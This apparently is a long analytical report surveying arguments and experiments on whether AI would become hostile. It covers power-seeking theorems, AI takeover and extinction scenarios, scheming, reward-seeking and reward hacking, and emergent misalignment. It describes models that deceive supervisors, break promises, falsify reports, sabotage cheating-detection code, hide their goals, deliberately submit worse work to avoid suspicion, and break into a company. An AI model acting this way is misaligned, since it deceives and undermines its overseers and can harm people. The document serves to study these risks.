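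The theorem does not require a random draw. Four fixed values, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 different orders. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of these orders, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions (rules that assign a reward to each state the AI can be in) favour keeping options open. Whatever the four values are, at least as many orders favour the path with more options as favour the path with fewer.

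They define power in a similar spirit, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer change. E is the average over possible reward functions. If the values in the example are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the room has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

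Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, where the player dies on meeting a ghost. Most reward functions make it best to avoid immediate death, because staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures open while dying leaves only one. This is true even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

The proof rests on several assumptions that real systems may not meet:

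- *The agent always finds the best plan.* Real systems rarely do. This matters less than it seems, because Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). It now covers any agent whose choices depend on the expected value of outcomes, as well as many other decision procedures that someone can redirect by changing a setting.
- *The world is simple.* It has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and the options have to match up in a particular way. The paper includes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.
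- *Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.* Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so some reward functions are much more likely than others.
- *The agent pursues the reward.* In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner applies the theory to trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". The game-playing agent that learned to run to a particular spot when its reward was for collecting a coin shows that training can produce something else.

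The last two are the hardest to defend for today's AI, because developers choose rewards carefully and do not know exactly what a model learns from them. The proof also does not show that these agents would come into conflict with people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say that they do not yet understand when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower anyone else. The figure of three in four is the share of arbitrary goals for which some other outcome is better than shutdown in one very simple world, not the probability that an AI will rebel.

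### Useful to have, or worth fighting for?

Bostrom claims that things like resources would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow objects that being a billionaire would help with all sorts of projects, but most people don't try to become one because it would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he would have plenty of uses for the money in a bank but wouldn't rob it even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

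To cause a catastrophe, AIs would have to seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments support only much weaker claims. By analogy, most people want some money, but far fewer would hurt others to get it, and hardly anyone is trying to take over the world.

Gallow tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligence with randomly chosen desires. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. When there are more acts or later choices, it leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose it is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. It takes the first only if that is its favourite, so it waits four times in five. The arithmetic is the same as in the shutdown example.

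But Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival or gathering resources. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game and certainly keeps it alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives roulette, it gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires will tend to play. The example is artificial, since an agent usually has to stay alive to get further choices. Still, it shows that such an agent tends to favour having more options, and favours survival only when survival provides them.

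A tendency can also be real but very small. Gallow notes that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. He considers an agent's preference for keeping its present desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but even this is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

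Thorstad's best objection to the power-seeking theorem uses a place he calls Dreamland, where an AI counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland replaces the single shutdown outcome at the fork with a hundred harmless ones, in which the AI counts sheep in slightly different ways. There are then 103 outcomes, and by the same counting the AI will choose Dreamland about 97% of the time. If this works, developers have an easy way to make AIs safe. If it fails because a sensible agent would see the hundred outcomes as much the same, then the number of outcomes wasn't a good guide to the agent's choice in the original example either.

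Defenders of the argument can accept the second alternative. A useful AI will probably have goals in the outside world, and for those goals a hundred kinds of sheep-counting are as bad as being switched off. This seems largely right, but it assumes something about which goals AIs will have, and the theorem was appealing because it seemed to need no such assumption. Thorstad makes a related point about a person who could either help an old lady across the street or rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements of the person's values rank a crime first, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

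Thorstad also doubts that advanced AIs will have goals as crude as those in the classic examples. Russell imagined a system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is evidence that the model knows what people would object to. But the orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that understands morality perfectly and doesn't act on it, and refusing in a chat doesn't require the model to give anything up. Experiments are needed to find out which goals training produces.

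Tarsney's view is between these critics' and Bostrom's. He proves that, under some definitions of power, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. He also proves that no definition can settle every comparison between positions. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome is certain to succeed in the first position but has a five-in-six chance in the second. An agent that wants one particular outcome has a one-in-three chance in the first and a one-in-two chance in the second. The better position depends on the agent's goals, so we can't predict its choice without knowing them.

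These difficulties fade as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Whatever the agent's goal, no position is better. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to be quite useful for predicting what an AI with a real chance of near-total control would do, unless the AI could do very well without such control or would have to sacrifice too much to seek it. The argument might be of little use for predicting the behaviour of an AI among many rivals, where grabbing power is risky and closes off other options. So the argument's usefulness depends heavily on the claim, which Caplan rejected, that one AI could pull far ahead of everyone else.

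### Why wouldn't they just trade?

People with opposed interests usually find a way to live together. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states want power but don't obliterate all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other states. Fighting also uses up resources and destroys things that both sides want. Economists point out that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade, by leaving some work to others and concentrating on what they do best.

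More power for one agent does not always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. They come into conflict when they want different things and nobody will give way.

Deals between states last partly because each side can hurt the other or supply something it needs. An AI that depended on people for electricity, chips and repairs would similarly have good reason to bargain, but it would lose that reason if it had its own power stations and robot factories. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, expects trade to last only until an AI can rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Horses could still do useful work, but for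 most of them it was no longer worth the cost of feed and stabling, and those that remain are kept mostly because some people like them.

Trade is therefore a good reason to expect peace only while AIs need people. Soares and his critics agree that after that, the outcome depends on whether the AI cares about people at all.

### Would an indifferent AI bother to kill people?

Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people still wouldn't leave them alone. A common objection is that the universe is large and the AI could get what it needs elsewhere, such as metal from uninhabited asteroids. Soares answers that it could use the Earth as well. It would take whatever yields more energy than it takes to collect, and living things contain a lot of energy. Even if it left them alone and only built a shell around the sun to capture the light, the Earth would freeze. Having built one superintelligence,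 people might also build another that could be a real competitor, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to get rid of them than to watch them forever.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied in the comments under Soares's essay. He thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but puts the chance nearer to 50% than 99%. He asked how much an AI would gain by killing everyone, and guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Keeping the Earth fit for people might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would happily spend more than that on protecting the environment or being kind to people they hardly care about. So even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain from killing them, though a tiny preference for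 killing them would matter just as much.

Christiano worries more about other routes to the same result. AIs at war with one another might have to seize resources quickly, regardless of the effect on people, because a few days' lead could decide the war. He considers this the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. A relatively weak AI might kill people because it had no other way to control them. Or an AI might want something specific that is bad for people, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. The possibility of war makes Tarsney's argument less reassuring, because having many rival AIs makes it harder for any one of them to take over but also gives them a reason to fight.

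Not all of these deaths would involve hostility. An AI that kills people to stop them building a rival is hostile, because harming them is how it achieves its goal. An AI that takes the sunlight and lets people freeze is not, strictly speaking, hostile, because their deaths do not help it. The old comparison with hatred misses this distinction, which affects what people could do about each danger. They could reduce the first by not being a threat, but this would not protect them from the second, where they would have to rely on the AI giving their survival some weight.

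Soares accepted part of Christiano's reply. He said his essay was meant to answer only why a completely indifferent AI would kill people, and acknowledged that it doesn't show an AI would be completely indifferent. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects it to satisfy that preference with an improved imitation of people rather than actual people. He also expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage fast enough to cut short any war over resources.

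Christiano has the stronger argument about resources, since a gain of one part in a billion is too small to make an outcome nearly certain. It is much less clear whether a slight concern for people would keep actual people alive. That depends on how a mind unlike any that exists would interpret a weak and vague preference, and both men are guessing. Another commenter in the thread first gave a 50% chance that a takeover by a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, then later lowered it to about 20%. If Christiano is right, people might survive only because keeping them alive takes few resources, in a world they no longer control.

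### What the argument establishes

Conflict doesn't require malice. Suppose an AI pursues long-term goals in the outside world, gives people's interests little or no weight, and is strong enough to override them easily. It would probably act against people whenever they threatened its goals or held something it needed, even if it had no feelings or survival instinct.

Orthogonality shows that such an AI is possible, and instrumental convergence explains why many different goals would lead it to the same behaviour. Neither establishes how likely anyone is to build one. That depends on what goals AIs end up with and how far the most capable AI gets ahead of people and other AIs. Caplan rejected the argument because of its claims about capability, and Thorstad mainly because of its claims about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about both.

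Whether to expect hostility by default depends partly on how an AI gets its goals. Developers train systems on human writing and reward them for being useful. This rules out most bizarre goals, such as dancing the Macarena or building tetrahedra, but may or may not rule out goals that are dangerous in subtler ways. If developers instead picked goals at random from everything possible, hostility would be a reasonable prediction for a sufficiently powerful AI, though even then Gallow would want to know more about the decisions it faced. The risk can also be serious without being likely. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

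## Does ordinary training give an AI hostile aims?

The conflict that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe requires an AI with the wrong goals. No developer wants to build one, so the AI would have to acquire those goals by accident during training. Theorists have argued for years about whether this would happen, and recent experiments provide direct evidence.

### More wrong goals than right ones

One reason to expect such an accident is that the wrong goals vastly outnumber the right ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this counting argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He calls an AI a schemer if it behaves well in training because it has worked out that this will help it gain power later, for some purpose its developers never intended. Almost any purpose would do. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants digits of pi both have a reason to behave well, and both get high scores. A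 non-schemer needs much more specific goals to get the same scores, close to whatever the training rewards. So schemers outnumber non-schemers among the possible AIs that would do well in training, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Such an AI would be hostile from the start, because it deceives its developers on purpose.

Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well in training, so the possibility should be taken seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance of scheming for AIs that have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme.

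Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody in which a network is trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and almost 20,000 possible answers for each pair. The number of ways to get the 992 examples right and answer everything else arbitrarily has about 430 million digits, and hardly any of those ways get even half of the new problems right. Networks trained on this task do learn to add, although the counting argument's logic implies that training should nearly always produce a network that has memorised its examples and can't add.

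Researchers have deliberately built some of these bad networks by rewarding a network for getting new cases wrong. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on anything else, yet their internal settings were often very similar to those of networks that worked. Ordinary training avoids these bad networks, so it must strongly favour some solutions over others. Counting the possible solutions doesn't take this into account.

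Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. You can count a die's outcomes as six faces or as all the angles at which it could come to rest, but those angles are not equally likely, since a die almost never settles on a corner. Thorstad's Dreamland example, with its hundred kinds of sheep-counting, showed the same weakness in the power-seeking theorem.

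The parody is a good reply to the strict argument, since training doesn't pick at random among everything that would score well. But Belrose and Pope also conclude that very little reason remains to worry about scheming, which doesn't follow. We can check whether a network has learned to add by giving it new sums. But suppose one AI wants to help its users, another wants high marks, and the graders give high marks for helping. The two behave alike on every new exercise, so success there can't show which of them training has produced. Even the coin-collecting agent coped well with new levels in one sense, since it ran competently to the usual spot. Researchers also took years to find methods that generalise as well as today's, and they could see from test results whenever they had failed. They couldn't detect a schemer that way, because its test results would look fine.

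Another objection is that an AI may not have the kind of goal the argument requires. Some writers on scheming picture a "goal slot" that could hold any goal, with a separate engine for achieving it. Belrose and Pope think training is more likely to produce many habits triggered by different situations, which people then summarise by saying that the AI wants something. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Someone could say that the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits, but considering more plans wouldn't lead it to blackmail the hospital's managers. It would instead find plans that the second program wrongly rates as low-risk, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. The example is reassuring about scheming, but the system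 would still fail patients who need surgery.

If Belrose and Pope are right, we should predict an AI's aims from the behaviour that training encourages. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that those aims depend on which patterns of thought training selects and how likely the model was to have each of them to begin with. In one of its examples, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for getting high scores from a second model that grades its work. The agent would earn reward whether it wanted to solve the user's problem, wanted the tests to pass, or simply wanted a high score. Counting the possible aims can't show which one the agent will learn, but experiments can provide some evidence.

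### Working for the marks

Wanting a high score is the candidate with the most evidence behind it. Researchers call this reward-seeking: the model has some idea of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Meinke (2026) complains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that people keep confusing it with reward hacking. The boat that circled for bonus items was hacking its reward, but it wasn't seeking reward because it had no concept of one. A model might also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it notices that it could write the expected answers straight into its program but does the job properly because it expects a grader to catch it. That model behaves exactly as the developers wanted, but its behaviour may change as soon as it believes that nobody is checking.

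Some models write down this kind of reasoning. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, and what looked like a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should please the grader, and answered 4. In another case, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But the researchers picked the o3 example for its clarity, and written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model acted. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When OpenAI's gpt-5.5 had to choose between a grader's preference and a user's in one test, it treated the choice as a trap and sided with the user.

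Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided both problems with the method described earlier, in which two copies of a model learn opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. Each copy learns its belief from several thousand invented articles, memos and transcripts. These documents never show an AI obeying the grader, because the model could imitate that behaviour.

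The grader's preferences had to conflict with someone else's. If a model adopts a coding style after learning only that the grader prefers it, the model may be assuming that users prefer it too. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required the style, the model concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted it. In the final version, the documents therefore always describe parties with conflicting preferences, such as a grader that prefers double quotation marks and users who prefer single ones.

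The researchers applied this test to several stages of an o3 training run that focused on ability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against an invented EU law. So the model was becoming more deferential mainly to the grader, rather than more obedient in general.

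Another test measured honesty, which matters more than the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Between an earlier stage of training and a late one, the rate at which the first copy broke its promise rose from 40% to 87%, while the second copy's rate fell from 24% to 9%. The gap between them grew from 16 points to 78. The pattern was the same in a second honesty test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

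The late model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it nearly always kept its word. Developers do want to reward honesty, but Højmark and colleagues point out that honesty of this kind may last only as long as the model believes that someone is grading it. It would also make ordinary safety tests less informative, since a model that is honest in order to score well will try to score well on those tests too.

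Training a model to cheat makes it more sensitive to the grader. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward-hack, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The change was much smaller in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which seemed to have absorbed the cheating less deeply.

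These results cover a few models and a narrow range of tasks, mostly coding. At least one attempt to repeat them did not find the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran the same kind of test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo's reinforcement learning was probably much lighter than o3's, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every model trained with reinforcement learning becomes a reward-seeker. However, Meinke, who worked on the original study, thinks models now become reward-seekers fairly consistently.

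The trend may also depend on how a company trains its models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Variety in the training tasks could be one pressure towards reward-seeking.

Varied training tends to strengthen general habits more than narrow tricks. As a rough illustration, suppose a model does 10,000 exercises. If they are all of one kind, a trick that works only on that kind can be practiced 10,000 times. If they are split evenly among 1,000 kinds, each such trick can be practiced only ten times, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can be practiced on all 10,000. Training will then tend to favor the habit, provided that it raises the score and carries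 over from one kind of task to another. In the same way, variety also strengthens habits that developers want, such as checking arithmetic.

This makes reward-seeking harder to fix than the coin problem. The coin agent learned the wrong lesson because its training was too uniform, and moving the coin around would have corrected it. More varied training won't distinguish an AI that aims to get high marks from its grader from one that aims to do the job, as long as a good grader rewards doing the job. If the rough calculation is right, more variety may even make reward-seeking more common. Developers would need cases where the two AIs would act differently and the grader still gives the right mark, and finding those cases requires knowing where their graders are wrong.

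An AI that seeks reward isn't necessarily scheming. It may want good marks for their own sake, or only as a way to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. The test doesn't distinguish between these motives, and it gives no evidence that o3 had a hidden long-term plan. An AI that wants good marks for their own sake is less alarming, but it could still do a lot of damage to get them. Meinke cites the attack on Hugging Face as an example. Nobody had rewarded OpenAI's agents for breaking into another company, but according to Meinke they did so in pursuit of a high score.

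### When a narrow fault spreads

Other experiments have produced something that looks much more like malice. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes for a user without mentioning the holes. Nothing in the examples was about violence, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

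On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice to a bored user, and named Nazi leaders as its preferred dinner guests. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. Most of its answers were still normal, and the 20% figure comes from questions that bring out the effect especially well.

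The control experiments are the most informative. Betley and colleagues trained one copy on secure code, and it behaved normally. They trained another on the same insecure code as before, but had the user ask for it to teach a computer security class, and that copy gave almost no misaligned answers. The insecure code can't have been the whole cause, because this copy learned to write it too. The difference was that in the original examples the assistant was quietly harming someone who trusted it, rather than helping with a lesson.

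A third comparison shows that the model had not just lost its restraint. The researchers trained a copy to go along with harmful requests, and it became much more willing to do so. The insecure-code model usually refused such requests, yet gave cruel answers to harmless questions. In another variant, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The misaligned answers then appeared almost only with that phrase, so ordinary testing would have missed them. One explanation of the effect is that the model had learned to play the sort of character who would sabotage a customer's code.

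No company would knowingly train an assistant on thousands of acts of sabotage. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), an Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, comes closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on exercises from Anthropic's real training programme that they had chosen because a model could cheat on them. One way to cheat was to make the program quit early with a signal that the testing software treated as success.

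The model learned to cheat, as expected. At around the same point, it also got worse on tests of quite different conduct, though nobody had trained it in these other behaviors. It cooperated with people who had harmful plans. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding what it wanted. When they asked it to work on part of the study's own code, which was meant to help detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

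Standard safety training in ordinary conversations only partly helped. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it worked as an agent. A company that tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the problem was gone.

A much simpler remedy worked better. The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. It still cheated almost all the time, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75–90%. This fits the result with the security class. Permitted cheating is just an odd exercise, whereas the model seems to learn something about how it behaves in general from cheating it knows is forbidden. But Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models still generalised badly after such instructions, and a company would much rather have a model that doesn't cheat at all.

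The rates in this study don't describe any finished product, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose the weak exercises. The mechanism still applies to ordinary training, because developers can't be sure that every exercise is sound. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found a related problem in four controlled settings. Models learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only when a situation looked like a test, or altering a score they had access to. In some cases, their normal performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common, so a developer watching the usual numbers would not have noticed. Some of the shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

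Good conduct might also spread from a narrow lesson, as bad conduct can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI set out to test whether rewarding models for truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations, from areas such as health and education, would improve their behaviour in situations outside the training. The insecure-code result gives some reason for hope, because the most natural reading is that the model already connects different kinds of good and bad behaviour, and training that changes one tends to change the rest. Developers can push in either direction if they know what their exercises teach.

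### Hostile and badly designed at once

These cases fit two of the rival accounts of conflict, hostility and design failure, equally well. The model that sabotaged the detector was hostile because it acted against the people it worked for. As far as anyone can tell, it did so on purpose, since it had written about hiding its aims and the damage would have helped cheating go unnoticed. The sabotage was also a design failure, because it resulted from exercises that rewarded cheating and nobody at Anthropic intended it. The o3 model that broke its promise is a milder case of the same thing. It deceived a supervisor to get a high score, and it pursued that score because of how people had trained it.

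The insecure-code model is harder to classify. Its answers about enslaving people read like malice because they served no other goal. But they were only text responses to survey questions, and the model had no observable plan, so they don't establish malice on their own. The trigger experiment also suggests that the model's apparent wish to do harm depended on whether the request contained a certain phrase, whereas people usually think of hatred as more constant.

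A design failure can be simple to correct early on. Adding a sentence to the training instructions largely stopped misconduct from spreading, which would be unexpected if intelligence inevitably produced hostility. Once a model has learned to hide its cheating, however, its behaviour makes the failure harder to correct. A developer then has to treat the model as a possible opponent, even though the original mistake was only a badly written test.

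None of this shows that the assistants people use are hostile. The o3 versions had no safety training, and the other experiments altered models on purpose. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" in late 2025 but was still very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). The o3 results are the most relevant to the question of the default, because that run left out safety training and nobody had set it up to produce misconduct. The resulting model would often deceive a supervisor to finish a task, but there was no sign that it wanted to hurt anybody.

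### Consistent aims or a hot mess?

All of this assumes that a misbehaving AI is pursuing a goal, but it might just be unreliable. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which is more common by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and comparing the mistakes. A model that makes the same mistake every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, but if its mistakes vary widely, it is harder to believe that it is pursuing any goal.

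They split the total error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and a model asked it four times answers 11, 15, 11 and 15. Its average answer is 13, so the bias is 3 and the squared bias is 9. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. The total error is 9 + 4 = 13, and the incoherence is 4/13, or about 31%. A model that always answered 13 would have an incoherence of zero, and one whose answers varied but averaged 10 would have 100%.

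The researchers used versions of this measure to test Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The clearest finding was that models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But even on a single question, errors were more incoherent when a model thought for longer than usual, although its accuracy was about the same. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked a question about being disconnected.

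Making models larger had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their ability to aim for the right point improved faster than their ability to hold a steady course.

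On this basis, Hägele and colleagues forecast that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. In this report's terms, that would be a design failure without hostility.

The definition is narrower than the everyday word "incoherent", which matters for that forecast. If the model that answered 11, 15, 11 and 15 were improved and now answered 9, 13, 9 and 13, its answers would be just as scattered, but their average would fall from 13 to 11. The squared bias would fall from 9 to 1 and the total error from 13 to 5, yet its incoherence would rise from 31% to 80%. So a rise in this measure needn't mean that a model is becoming more erratic. Hägele and colleagues say that the measure describes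 what errors are made of, not how many there are, but a reader who sees only the phrase "more incoherent" will probably take it to mean something else.

Varied behaviour can also serve a single goal. A thief who tries a different window each night is still trying to get in, even though his choice of window would look random if someone scored it. Multiple-choice exams are weak evidence about goals for another reason. When a model gets a chemistry question wrong in five different ways, the likeliest explanation is missing knowledge, so the errors don't reveal its goals. The researchers needed tasks with clear right answers to measure bias at all, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about open-ended or hidden goals, which are the kind that the argument about hostile AI concerns.

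The theory behind the forecast also has a weakness, because it relies on another counting argument, this time for the opposite conclusion. Hägele and colleagues argue that only a vanishingly small share of the ways a complicated system could behave involve steadily pursuing a fixed goal, so nobody should expect an AI to do so without considerable effort. If Belrose and Pope are right that counting possibilities doesn't show what training will produce, this argument doesn't show that training will produce an incoherent AI. Companies also put considerable effort into making AI pursue goals steadily, because an agent that loses track of its task halfway through is hard to sell.

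The study dates from the summer of 2025, and agents now finish much longer jobs, which they can do only by correcting more of their own errors. It found that averaging several attempts reduces scatter in proportion to the number of attempts but does not reduce bias. If developers keep finding ways to make agents steadier, the mistakes that remain will increasingly be the consistent ones. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a similar trend, in which the misalignment of current AIs is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations.

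The Hot Mess paper is more compatible than its title suggests with the worry that models will pursue what training rewards rather than what people intend. Its tasks were scored well, so a model that did what training rewarded also did what people wanted. Where scoring is poor, Hägele and colleagues expect the gap between what people reward and what they intend to cause most of the errors of very capable models, because other sources of error would shrink. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and badly chosen goals. Their forecast of accidents responds to a different worry, that an AI will coherently pursue a goal nobody rewarded, like the schemer in Carlsmith's argument. Such an AI remains possible, but there is much stronger evidence for models that pursue reward.

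## Do stories about evil AI make real AI behave worse?

A model's pretraining text includes a huge amount of writing about AI, such as plot summaries of *2001* and *The Terminator*, news reports about misbehaving chatbots, and the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. When developers then train the model to act as an AI assistant, it may draw on what it learned from that text about how AIs behave. If the text mostly shows AIs deceiving people and resisting shutdown, the model might do the same, and people's warnings about hostile AI could help to cause it. Alexander Turner, whose power-seeking theorem came up earlier, wrote about this possibility in 2025 under the name "self-fulfilling misalignment".

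### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's research blog, sets out the theory behind this worry. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to represent what the people in it want and believe. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas, including real and fictional people and AIs. A chat with an assistant is then like a script in which the user writes one part and the model writes the lines of a character called the Assistant. Post-training refines that character, and its traits largely explain how the finished product behaves. Marks and colleagues credit the basic idea to several earlier writers.

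The theory also predicts that training a model on an example response will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. Suppose, for illustration, that a model starts with a 90% chance that the Assistant is conscientious and a 10% chance that it is a saboteur. A conscientious programmer hides a security hole in a customer's code 1% of the time, and a saboteur does so 50% of the time. After one example of a hidden hole, the odds of a conscientious Assistant to a saboteur are 0.9 × 0.01 to 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.009 to 0.05, so the chance of a saboteur has risen from 10% to about 85%. If the customer had asked for insecure code to teach a class, both characters would have written it and the odds would not have changed. This fits the security-class result in the emergent misalignment experiments.

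In this picture, stories about AI affect the starting odds. A model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, so it draws on the AIs in its pretraining text. Marks and colleagues point out that many fictional AIs, such as HAL 9000, are bad role models. Post-training supplies so many examples that they could outweigh the starting odds, unless a new situation makes it unclear whether the same character is still speaking.

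A description can change a model's behaviour even without an example to copy. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had never seen Pangolin do so. Other researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

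Researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". Claude's training very probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, which are a stock example in arguments about AI takeover. The completion shows that the model drew on those arguments for a plausible secret to give an AI. It doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers had supplied that premise themselves.

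Most human characters think of themselves as conscious and deserving of decent treatment, so Marks and colleagues use the theory to predict that the model may portray the Assistant the same way. If the Assistant also appears to believe that people have mistreated it, for example by making it do menial work it never agreed to, the model may portray it as resentful, and a resentful character might sabotage its developer. This could happen even if the AI feels nothing. Training an assistant to deny that it has any moral status might not help, because the model could infer that the character is lying under pressure. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

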